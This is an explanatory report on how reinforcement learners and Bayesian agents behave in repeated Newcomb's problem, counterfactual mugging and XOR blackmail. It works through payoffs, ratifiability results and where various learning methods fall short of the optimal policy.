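# How learning agents behave in repeated counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail

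## What are the two problems, and what changes when they are repeated?

Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. In each, a predictor works out what the agent would do in a certain situation and acts on that prediction, whether or not the situation ever occurs. Philosophers mostly discuss them as one-off dilemmas in which the agent knows all the rules, but an agent can also face the same dilemma repeatedly, starting with no knowledge of the rules and learning only from its own experience. Several natural learning methods do not lead such an agent to the most profitable way to behave.

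### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the simplest problem involving a predictor, is older than both counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. According to Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past guesses were 99% correct has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left box B empty otherwise.

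Agents that take only box B receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while agents that take both average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the contents of box B are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only B. Schwarz notes that philosophers have argued over the choice for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

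### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a predictor called Omega that is honest and never wrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when paying the $100 brings nothing in return because the $10,000 was available only on heads.

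Before the toss, however, a disposition to pay has the higher expected value. If Omega always predicts correctly, an agent disposed to pay gains $10,000 half the time and loses $100 half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 a round. An agent disposed to refuse never pays or wins anything, so it averages $0. If Omega predicts correctly only with probability c, a payer averages 5,000c − 50 dollars and a refuser averages 5,000(1 − c) dollars, so paying is still better when c exceeds 0.505.

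Nesov ruled out two easy solutions. The agent could not commit in advance because it did not know about the game, and he added in a postscript that the deal is unique, so the agent will never see Omega again. Repetition removes both restrictions. An agent that expects another toss tomorrow can decide today how it will respond, although people still disagree about whether expected value calculated before the toss is a fair standard for judging what the agent does after tails.

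### XOR blackmail

XOR means "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. In XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if it received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The predictor explains this rule in full in the letter.

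Yudkowsky and Soares state the problem in this form, as does *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, announced an earlier version of that paper in *New paper* (2017) and presented XOR blackmail as a new problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares credit the idea to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which calls its version "Evidential Blackmail". In that version, an investor has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million because a scandal brings down a chief executive, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. A policy of paying costs the investor $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million.

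The termite story has milder figures and the same shape. Suppose that termites strike with probability 0.1. An agent's disposition then settles which rounds bring a letter:

| | Termites (probability 0.1) | No termites (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays on a letter | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Agent that refuses on a letter | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

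A payer loses an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 a round, and a refuser loses $100,000. Levinstein and Soares's calculation would give $101,000 for the payer with these numbers, because they also charge it $1,000 in rounds with termites. But a payer with termites gets no letter, so it pays nothing. The refuser does better under either calculation, however accurate the predictor is, because both agents get termites equally often and only the payer ever pays the $1,000.

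Comparing the two agents only in rounds with a letter is misleading. The payer receives a letter in nine rounds out of ten and loses $1,000 in each of those rounds. The refuser receives a letter in one round out of ten and loses $1,000,000 each time. Anyone who looked only at these rounds would conclude that paying saves $999,000.

### What three decision theories recommend

The standard theories of rational choice disagree about how an agent should work out what would follow from each action. The symbol V stands for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, and a for an action it is considering.

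An evidential decision theorist chooses "the most auspicious action", as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) puts it. The agent maximises E(V | x, a), the expected value given the observation x and the action a, so the calculation includes any correlation between the action and the state of the world.

A causal decision theorist chooses the action with the best effects, which means maximising E(V | x, do(a)). The operator do(a) sets the action to a, updates everything the action causes, and leaves everything else unchanged, including any earlier predictions.

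Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. The agent asks which output would have the best results, given that every accurate prediction of the procedure would change with it. If F(x) is the procedure's output on the input x, the agent chooses the action a that maximises E(V | do(F(x) = a)). The observation x only determines which of the procedure's outputs the agent is choosing, so the agent does not restrict its calculation to worlds in which x happened.

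In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot affect what is in box B. The evidential and functional agents both take only box B. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point to this agreement between the evidential and functional agents when they deny that Newcomb's problem shows what is wrong with evidential reasoning.

The evidential and functional agents do act differently in XOR blackmail. After receiving the letter, the evidential agent pays because it reasons that if it pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000, whereas if it refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. The causal agent keeps its money because it gives termites the same probability whatever it does. The functional agent also keeps its money, but because a procedure that paid would change when letters arrive, not whether there are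 termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the evidential agent pays even when it knows that it will, and refuses only if it gives paying a probability of exactly zero, in which case it cannot compute an expectation conditional on paying.

In the mugging, the evidential and causal agents both take tails as given, compare −$100 with $0, and refuse. The functional agent compares a procedure that outputs "pay" on tails with one that outputs "refuse", calculates $4,950 for the first and $0 for the second, and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same pattern in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, though they do not discuss the mugging. On seeing box B full, evidential and causal agents take both boxes. The functional agent leaves the $1,000, because if its procedure took both boxes on seeing them full, box B would probably have been empty.

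| | Newcomb's problem | Mugging, after tails | Blackmail, letter in hand | Average per round, mugging / blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Refuses | Refuses | $0 / −$100,000 |
| Evidential | Takes box B only | Refuses | Pays | $0 / −$100,900 |
| Functional | Takes box B only | Pays | Refuses | $4,950 / −$100,000 |

The functional agent has the best averages, but it starts with a lot of information. Its calculation needs a graph of what depends on what. The graph must already show that Omega's payment depends on the agent's procedure and that the presence of termites does not. Yudkowsky and Soares call inferring such dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. An agent that has to learn the rules faces much the same task.

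### The repeated version

In the repeated version, the agent faces the same problem many times. In each round it makes an observation, acts if it has a decision to make, and receives a reward. In the mugging, the observation is either heads, or tails with a demand for $100. The reward is $10,000 or $0 after heads, and −$100 or $0 after tails. In the blackmail, the observation is a letter or no letter, and the reward is the total loss for that round, including any termite damage. Each round has a new coin flip or a new house, and the predictor considers only what the agent would do in that round, given its experience so far.

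Under this last condition, paying Omega today does not earn the agent a prize tomorrow. The problem would be easier if Omega relied on the agent's past payments instead, because a causal agent that knew this would pay to build a reputation that earns later prizes.

In the one-shot stories the agent knows the rules, because Omega explains the deal and the blackmailer sets out the scheme in the letter. In the repeated versions the agent gets no explanation. The letter contains only a demand, and the $10,000 either arrives or doesn't. An agent that has refused to pay on every tails so far has received zero after both heads and tails, so its record contains no evidence that it could win a prize.

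A policy, as Soares and Fallenstein use the word, is a rule that gives the agent's action after each possible observation. For an agent with a memory, the rule may depend on the whole history, and it may give probabilities instead of a definite action. The optimal policy has the highest average reward per round, judged before the agent observes anything in the round. An agent following it pays in the mugging and refuses to pay in the blackmail.

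Discounting gives an endless series of rewards a finite total by counting a reward t rounds ahead at γᵗ of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The quantity (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) is then a weighted average of the rewards, and its expected value is $4,950 for an agent that always pays Omega. With γ = 0.99, the agent cares about roughly the next hundred rounds. Each action affects only its own round's reward, so γ doesn't change which policy is best in these two problems. It does matter for learning, because a higher γ makes it worthwhile to spend more rounds on experiments that reduce immediate rewards.

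An agent's regret after T rounds is T times the optimal policy's average reward per round, minus the agent's expected total reward. An agent that always refuses in the mugging has a regret of $4,950 a round, or $495,000 after a hundred rounds. An agent that always pays in the blackmail has a regret of $900 a round, or $90,000 after a hundred. The comparison has to let the predictor respond to the optimal policy. If one kept Omega's payments fixed and changed only the agent's answers on tails, refusing would always look $50 a round better than paying, and an agent that minimised "regret" in that sense would have the wrong objective.

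A learner converges to optimal performance when its regret per round shrinks to zero. Its total regret may still grow, so long as it grows more slowly than T. For an agent that discounts, the corresponding condition is that the gap between its weighted average and that of the optimal policy vanishes as γ approaches 1. A learner whose behaviour has stopped changing may still fall short of optimal performance. If it has settled on refusing Omega, its regret rises by $4,950 a round for ever. A learner that never stops experimenting also falls short. If it pays on tails except for a random 1% of the time, it averages $4,900.50 a round, which is $49.50 less than the optimal policy, however long it plays.

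### Action predictors and policy predictors

Most learners experiment at random, at least for a while, so it matters how much of the randomness the predictor can foresee. An action predictor foresees the agent's actual action, either because the agent is deterministic or because the predictor can see its random bits. A policy predictor knows only the probability of each action, so its guess is independent of which action the agent draws. Levinstein and Soares illustrate the difference with a story about Death, who predicts which of two cities a person will be in and waits there. Tossing a mental coin doesn't help if Death can foresee how it lands, but a truly indeterministic coin, which the person can buy for $1, gives them an even chance of living.

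Both kinds of predictor behave the same way against an agent that never randomises, but they can differ when it does. Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem tosses a fair coin to choose between one box and two, and that the predictor makes only the errors that chance makes unavoidable. An action predictor fills box B in exactly those rounds in which the agent takes it alone, so one-boxing always yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing always yields $1,000. A policy predictor samples its prediction from the agent's own probabilities, so it fills box B in half of all rounds, regardless of the agent's toss. One-boxing then yields $500,000 on average and two-boxing $501,000. The agent averages $500,500 with either predictor, but the different relation between action and reward reverses which action looks better.

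XOR blackmail behaves similarly. Suppose the agent pays at random on half of the letters it receives. With an action predictor, there are never termites when the agent pays and always termites when it refuses, so the rewards are −$1,000 after paying and −$1,000,000 after refusing. With a policy predictor, termites occur in 10% of the rounds with a letter, whatever the agent does, so the average rewards are −$101,000 after paying and −$100,000 after refusing. (If the agent paid on only one letter in ten, termites would occur in half of the rounds with a letter, still equally often after paying and refusing.) A policy predictor also sends some letters that break the rule, because its prediction sometimes differs from the agent's random choice. Refusing every letter is still the optimal policy against both predictors.

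In the mugging, the distinction has no effect on the rewards, because the prediction and the action never affect the reward in the same round. Omega gives the prize only after heads, and it asks for money only after tails. An agent that pays with probability p averages 4,950p dollars per round against either kind of predictor. After tails, it always finds that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, because any prize comes after heads, when it has no decision to make.

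## What does a learner that follows past rewards end up doing?

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error, guided only by the rewards it receives. A value learner, one of the simplest such agents, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the reward to expect from action a after observation x. It updates the estimate after each new result and comes to favour the action with the highest estimate. It stores only these estimates, which are averages of past rewards, and has no model of Omega, the blackmailer or the termites.

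The best-known method is Q-learning. When the agent takes action a after observation x, receives reward r and then observes x′, it makes the update

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α)Q(x, a) + α(r + γ max Q(x′, a′)),

where the learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. In the repeated mugging and blackmail, the term with γ adds the same amount on average to every action, so only the current round's reward affects the ranking.

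A value learner also has to try actions that look inferior, or it might never correct a bad estimate. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and as the temperature falls it chooses the action with the highest estimate more often.

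### Learning against an action predictor

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing always earns more than two-boxing against a predictor that foresees the action, so the learner comes to take one box, which is the optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that when the predictor's accuracy is fixed, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, in which rewards and next states depend only on the present state and the action. Value learners are designed for such environments.

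Their examples do not include XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging. This report's figures for those two problems are calculations from the rules of the problems, not published results.

In the blackmail, the learner loses $1,000 every time it pays and $1,000,000 every time it refuses, as in the earlier example of an agent that pays at random. After one payment and one refusal, it ranks paying above refusing, and no later experience reverses the ranking. It ends up paying every time it gets a letter, with a regret of $900 a round.

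The learner's estimates for paying and refusing are both correct, but they leave out how often letters arrive. Once the learner always pays, termites strike only in rounds without a letter. It takes no action in those rounds, so the termite damage lowers neither estimate.

The agent can learn to pay even when the predictor is poor. If the predictor is right only 50.2% of the time, the chance of termites given a letter is 9.93% when the agent pays and 10.07% when it refuses. That difference is worth about $1,440, more than the $1,000 demanded.

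In the mugging, the learner compares −$100 for paying after tails with $0 for refusing, and learns to refuse. While it is still equally likely to pay or refuse, it wins the prize on half of all heads and averages $2,475 a round. As it learns to refuse, it stops winning prizes and its average falls to $0. Its estimate for heads also falls, from $5,000 to $0, but this doesn't lower its estimate for either action after tails.

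### Learning against a policy predictor

If the agent takes one box with probability p in Newcomb's problem, a policy predictor fills box B with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes. One-boxing averages 1,000,000p dollars, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. Raising p would increase both averages, but comparing the two actions at any given p favours taking both boxes.

In the blackmail, let q be the probability that the agent pays on receiving a letter. Letters come either with termites and a prediction of refusal, or without termites and with a prediction of payment, so

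P(termites | letter) = 0.1(1 − q) / (0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q).

At q = 0.9 this probability is 1.22% whichever action the agent draws, and the average rewards are about −$13,200 for paying and −$12,200 for refusing. The averages depend on q, but paying is always $1,000 worse. A learner that compares the actions under a fixed policy therefore learns to refuse, which is optimal.

The result for counterfactual mugging is the same as before. The following table shows the policy this comparison leads to in each problem and how much less reward per round that policy yields than the optimal one.

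| | Action predictor | Policy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box; loses nothing | Takes both boxes; loses $999,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Pays; loses $900 | Refuses; loses nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses; loses $4,950 | Refuses; loses $4,950 |

Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with imprecise hypotheses, has claimed that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner will converge to one-boxing in repeated Newcomb's problem. She has also said that such learners fail in the mugging and the blackmail. All three claims match the action-predictor column. Kosoy had a perfect predictor in mind, which amounts to an action predictor. She considers a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities a harder case, because the agent would struggle to learn from experience that the predictor responds to them.

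Bell and colleagues deliberately chose the harder case. They argue that an AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code can predict the probabilities of its actions. Their result about Newcomb's problem therefore concerns a different environment from Kosoy's claim.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the next state may also depend directly on the agent's policy. Their everyday example is a self-driving car. If a car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers wouldn't know which days those were, and the experiment might show that caution is beneficial. But once other drivers learn that self-driving cars are always cautious, they may cut the cars off more often, reducing the benefit.

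A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Formally, let q_π(a | x) be the true expected value of taking action a after observation x when the agent follows policy π. Then π is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability after x maximises q_π(a | x). In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields 10 or 0 and two-boxing yields 15 or 5. The more likely the agent is to one-box, the more likely each action is to yield its higher payoff. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the agent gets 10 but could get 15 by deviating, whereas always two-boxing is, because the agent gets 5 and would get 0 by deviating.

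The paper's central theorem assumes that the learner, in the limit, takes only actions whose estimated values are highest or nearly so, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If such a learner converges, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable in every state that it visits infinitely often. Otherwise some other action would have a higher true value, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from that policy. Q-learning and two related methods meet the accuracy condition if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that varies continuously with the policy.

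In the mugging, refusing after tails is $100 better than paying under every policy, so always refusing is the only ratifiable policy. By the theorem, no value learner that satisfies the assumptions can converge to paying. With a policy predictor, the only ratifiable policies in the other two problems are taking both boxes and refusing the blackmailer.

Unless the learner keeps exploring forever, Bell and colleagues can prove only the weaker condition that all the actions a policy actually takes must be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition. A learner that happened to start by paying Omega and soon stopped exploring could keep paying indefinitely, but only because it never learned that refusing after tails is cheaper.

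Philosophers disagree about whether rational choices have to be ratifiable. These learners make ratifiable choices because of how they learn, and this may keep them from earning the most reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) concludes that agents in such environments should evaluate policies more directly instead of only learning the values of actions.

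A similar conflict arises in performative reinforcement learning, which studies environments that change in response to the policy an agent deploys. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) study repeated retraining, in which a learner optimises its policy for the current environment, deploys it, and then optimises again for the environment that results. They prove that a regularised version of retraining converges to a "performatively stable" policy under certain assumptions about how the environment responds. They extend the result to learners that take gradient steps and to learners with limited data.

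Stability of this kind is close to ratifiability, and it doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for pursuing stable policies that are suboptimal, and asks whether an algorithm can reach the optimal policy instead. In the mugging, refusing is the stable policy, while paying is the optimal one. If Omega is currently awarding the prize on every head, retraining teaches the agent to refuse on tails, because refusing saves $100 and the retraining step treats the prizes as fixed. Once the agent deploys the new policy, the prizes disappear, and retraining again gives it no reason to go back to paying.

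### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every environment that varies continuously with the policy has at least one ratifiable policy. A learner may still fail to reach one. In Death in Damascus, where the agent chooses between two cities, the only ratifiable policy against a policy predictor is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also optimal. An ε-greedy learner always favours one action, so it can't converge to an even mixture and keeps switching which city it favours.

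Softmax learners can mix their actions, but they don't always converge either. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and only one ratifiable policy, choosing each action a third of the time. Near this policy, the rewards push the learner further away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that a large class of learners, including softmax learners whose temperature falls to zero slowly enough, almost surely never converges to this policy.

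They also ran simulations on an asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which going to Aleppo yields 5 instead of 0 when Death is there. The ratifiable policy, again optimal, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax learners' temperature at step n was n to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each α on a coarse grid and 510,000 for each α on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. A run counted as successful if the estimated reward for going to Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, since an agent that always went there would get only 5. The learners converged reliably when they cooled slowly enough.

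The results were less encouraging in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In five runs each, softmax learners showed no sign of converging, and ε-greedy learners switched between actions in increasingly long cycles. The paper conjectures, without proof, that neither kind of learner settles in this game. It does not include simulations of the mugging or the blackmail.

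Failure to converge also matters in XOR blackmail. Consider an ε-greedy learner that keeps plain averages, experiments on 1% of letters, and faces a policy predictor. Suppose it has come to pay by default. The predictor then expects payment 99% of the time, so only about 0.11% of letters come with termites. The average rewards are about −$2,121 for paying and −$1,121 for refusing. The learner needs about 1,100 experimental refusals, spread over some 110,000 letters, just to reduce the standard error of its average for refusing to $1,000.

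Eventually, the learner's average reward for refusing exceeds its average for paying, and it switches to refusing. But once it habitually refuses, 91.7% of letters come with termites, and a refusal brings an average loss of about $917,000. When about one in 900 of all its refusals comes from such periods, these losses cancel the $1,000 advantage of refusing, and the learner returns to paying. This cycle can continue indefinitely, with the learner paying on about 99% of letters and losing about $880 a round compared with the optimum.

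A habit of refusing is less stable. While the learner refuses, one in twelve of its experimental payments is made when there are no termites and loses only $1,000, so a little early luck can make paying look better. Once the learner switches to paying, its losses are small, and the average result of paying improves.

This calculation qualifies the policy-predictor column of the table. Refusing is the only policy that the learner can converge to, but a learner that doesn't converge may nearly always pay. This can happen because the learner's averages combine rounds from different periods. A learner that held its probabilities fixed for a long stretch and compared the two actions only within that stretch would find that refusing left it $1,000 better off, and would switch to refusing for good.

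The same mechanism helps the learner in Newcomb's problem. A learner that habitually takes one box will sometimes find that two boxes look better, switch, find box B empty, and switch back. Theorems by Bell and colleagues on the long-run frequencies of actions allow this behaviour. An action that looks better as an occasional experiment can still have a limiting frequency of zero if it does badly once it becomes the habit. Kosoy's claim may therefore describe how some learners behave most of the time, even with a policy predictor, although their policies can't converge to one-boxing.

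No such cycle helps the learner in counterfactual mugging. After tails, refusing yields $0 whether the learner does it out of habit or as an experiment, and paying always costs $100.

### Policy-gradient learners

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the parameters of its policy directly, without needing a table of values, and makes actions more probable when high rewards follow them. Bell and colleagues leave these learners for future work, but a short calculation shows what the standard update does in the mugging.

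Let the agent pay after tails with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the parameter it adjusts. The update multiplies the reward that follows an action by the derivative of the logarithm of that action's probability. The derivative is 1 − p for paying and −p for refusing. Tails comes up half the time, and a payment costs $100, so the average update per round is proportional to

0.5 × p × (1 − p) × (−100) = −50p(1 − p).

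Refusals contribute nothing to the update because their reward is zero. Rounds that land heads contribute nothing either, because the agent takes no action in them whose probability the $10,000 could raise. The agent's average reward is 4,950p, and its true slope with respect to θ is 4,950p(1 − p). The update leaves out 5,000p(1 − p), the rate at which the expected prize on heads rises as the agent becomes more willing to pay. It therefore has the wrong sign, and the agent learns to refuse.

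Crediting rewards to actions in earlier rounds would not help. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (2020) describes policy-gradient methods as crediting an action with all the rewards that come after it, which is right on average but very noisy. A prize in round five would then count equally in favour of a payment or a refusal in round three, since the prize depends on the policy in round five and not on the earlier action. The two contributions to θ are p(1 − p) and −(1 − p)p times the expected prize, so they cancel.

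*The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners match rewards to actions, points out that the method assumes future actions are never responsible for past rewards. In the mugging, no later action causes the prize either. Omega awards it based on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails, so the record of that round contains no payment by the agent to reinforce.

The blackmail with an action predictor has the same gap. Suppose that, in each round, the agent is set to pay with probability q if a letter comes. If it adjusts q in the same way, its average update from rounds with letters is 99,100q(1 − q), which pushes it strongly towards paying. The true slope is −900q(1 − q). The difference of 100,000q(1 − q) comes from rounds in which the agent would have paid but the house has termites. No letter arrives in those rounds, so the agent takes no action and the update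 leaves out the $1,000,000 loss.

An update could include the missing terms only if the learner could estimate how the rewards change with its policy. One way is to try whole policies and compare their average rewards, but that is a different method of learning.

### Bounded inductive agents

All the learners above experiment at random. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for learning agents that doesn't depend on randomness or use the rewards that untaken actions would have earned.

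In each round, the agent picks an option and states an estimate of its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have evidence against it. It has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation in a set of test rounds, and the total shortfall of the rewards against the promises in those rounds must grow without limit.

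Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can satisfy both requirements by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but a small regular allowance lets them bid again later.

One consequence is that if an option guarantees at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the limit. A hypothesis that recommends the option and predicts exactly the guaranteed reward never overestimates, so the agent can't go on estimating less. The paper concludes that its agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because taking only box B guarantees $1,000,000 when the action predictor is accurate.

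They do not discuss the blackmail or the mugging, but the same theorem applies if each letter, or each demand from Omega, counts as one decision. The theory requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the dollar amounts must be rescaled, which doesn't affect the argument. With an action predictor, paying the blackmailer guarantees a loss of no more than $1,000. The agent must therefore lose no more than $1,000 per letter on average, which it can do only by paying on practically all of them. Each time it tests a hypothesis that recommends refusing and promises a loss of $0, it loses $1,000,000.

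In the mugging, refusing after tails guarantees $0, while paying always loses $100. The agent must average at least $0 on tails, so the share of tails rounds in which it pays must shrink to zero. The result is the same if heads counts as a round with only one option. An agent that always paid would then have to estimate at least $10,000 after heads and at least $0 after tails, an average of at least $5,000 a round. It would earn an average of only $4,950, so its estimates would be too high, violating the first requirement.

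Bounded inductive agents thus make the same choice as the value learner does against an action predictor, though for a different reason. Their criterion is explicitly short-sighted, namely the highest reward in the present decision. If the agent instead chose among whole policies before the coin toss, the hypothesis recommending payment could predict almost $4,950 a round, and the reward would be at least that high on average.

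Oesterheld and colleagues also choose not to have their agents minimise regret against a fixed prediction, the measure that gave the wrong objective in the mugging. In their example, a predictor reads the probability p with which the agent takes one box. One-boxing gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing gives p/4 more. The agent's expected reward rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Its regret is p²/4, which is smallest at p = 0, so an agent that minimised regret would always two-box and get the lowest possible expected reward.

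### Is reinforcement learning a form of evidential decision theory?

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues that an agent repeating the actions that were followed by high rewards in similar past problems will act as an evidential decision theorist. A value learner does this because its table holds estimates of E(V | x, a), which an evidential decision theorist maximises. Against an action predictor, the learner takes one box in Newcomb's problem, pays in XOR blackmail and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as evidential decision theory recommends.

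Against a policy predictor, the choices that look best under a fixed policy are those of causal decision theory: take both boxes, refuse the blackmailer and refuse Omega. The learner uses the same method as before, but the random draw that selects its action is now independent of the prediction and of whether there are termites, as in a randomised trial. Observing the action therefore gives the learner no information about the hidden state, so E(V | x, a) equals E(V | x, do(a)), the quantity that a causal decision theorist maximises.

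This equality holds only while the agent's probabilities stay the same. An evidential decision theorist who was unsure how likely it was to one-box could treat one-boxing as evidence that it tends to one-box, and so that box B is full. An ε-greedy learner that pools its averages over many periods picks up a similar correlation, because the rounds in which it one-boxes come mostly from periods in which the predictor expected one-boxing. Its behaviour can therefore look like an evidential decision theorist's even with a policy predictor.

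The learner's behaviour also depends on what it assigns values to. Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, learners assigned values directly to policies, and that such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. When the options are policies, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility even against a policy predictor.

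Oesterheld (2019) shows that when an overseer assigns the rewards, the agent's behaviour can depend on both the decision theory it uses to maximise reward and the one the overseer uses to judge its actions. In the repeated mugging and blackmail, the rewards come directly from the outcomes, so only the agent's decision theory matters.

The claim that "reinforcement learning is evidential decision theory" is therefore accurate for a value learner facing an action predictor, but too broad as a general rule. In the mugging, evidential and causal decision theorists both refuse to pay, as does any learner that accurately values each action after tails and picks the one with the highest value.

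## Why does a Bayesian reinforcement learner have no guarantee of success?

Unlike a value learner, a Bayesian reinforcement learner keeps a model of where its rewards come from. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how its surroundings work, assigns each a probability, and plans ahead using its current beliefs. It might work out that Omega's prizes are connected to its own willingness to pay, but only if its list includes a hypothesis of that kind.

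### Prior, updating and planning

In this field, an environment is a function that takes the history so far and the agent's present action, and returns probabilities for the next percept, meaning the next observation and the reward that comes with it. Write ν(e | h, a) for the probability that environment ν gives to percept e after history h and action a. The learner's prior gives each environment a weight w(ν). After each percept, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the environments that expected it and lowers the others:

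w(ν | h, a, e) = w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Here ξ(e | h, a) is the average of all the environments' predictions, weighted by the learner's current beliefs. The learner follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. When planning, it considers what it would learn from each action, so it will give up some reward to run an experiment if the information is worth more than the reward it loses.

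A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a common way to write down an environment. A POMDP has a hidden state. Each action moves it to a new state with fixed probabilities, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next percept. The learner can infer probabilities for the hidden state from the history, so every POMDP defines an environment ν(e | h, a).

### What realizability guarantees

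Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume realizability, which means that the learner gives the true environment a positive prior weight, however small. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a "grain of truth". By a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, the learner's predictions about the whole future under its policy then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever that policy is. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that the environment may keep changing. They also cite a bound of log(1/w) on the learner's total prediction error, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. A weight of one in a million allows about 20 bits of error over all time.

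A learner that predicts accurately can still make bad decisions, because the theorem covers only the policy that the learner actually follows. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* notes that the learner may keep false beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes Laurent Orseau's "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent eventually decides that the expected payoff of more exploration is too small to justify it. If the environment changes after that, the agent doesn't find out. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior learns to act optimally in every computable environment, even in a weak sense. According to *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), this failure can occur even with a finite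 list of deterministic environments that all have positive weight.

In the worst cases, the agent has what *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) calls a dogmatic prior. This prior makes the agent nearly certain that departing from some fixed policy would bring zero reward forever, so it always follows the policy and never finds out that it is wrong.

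More exploration can fix this. Under Thompson sampling, a learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that such learners converge to an approximate equilibrium in unknown computable environments with several agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. The paper proves that the agent's value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, as long as it plans only a bounded distance ahead.

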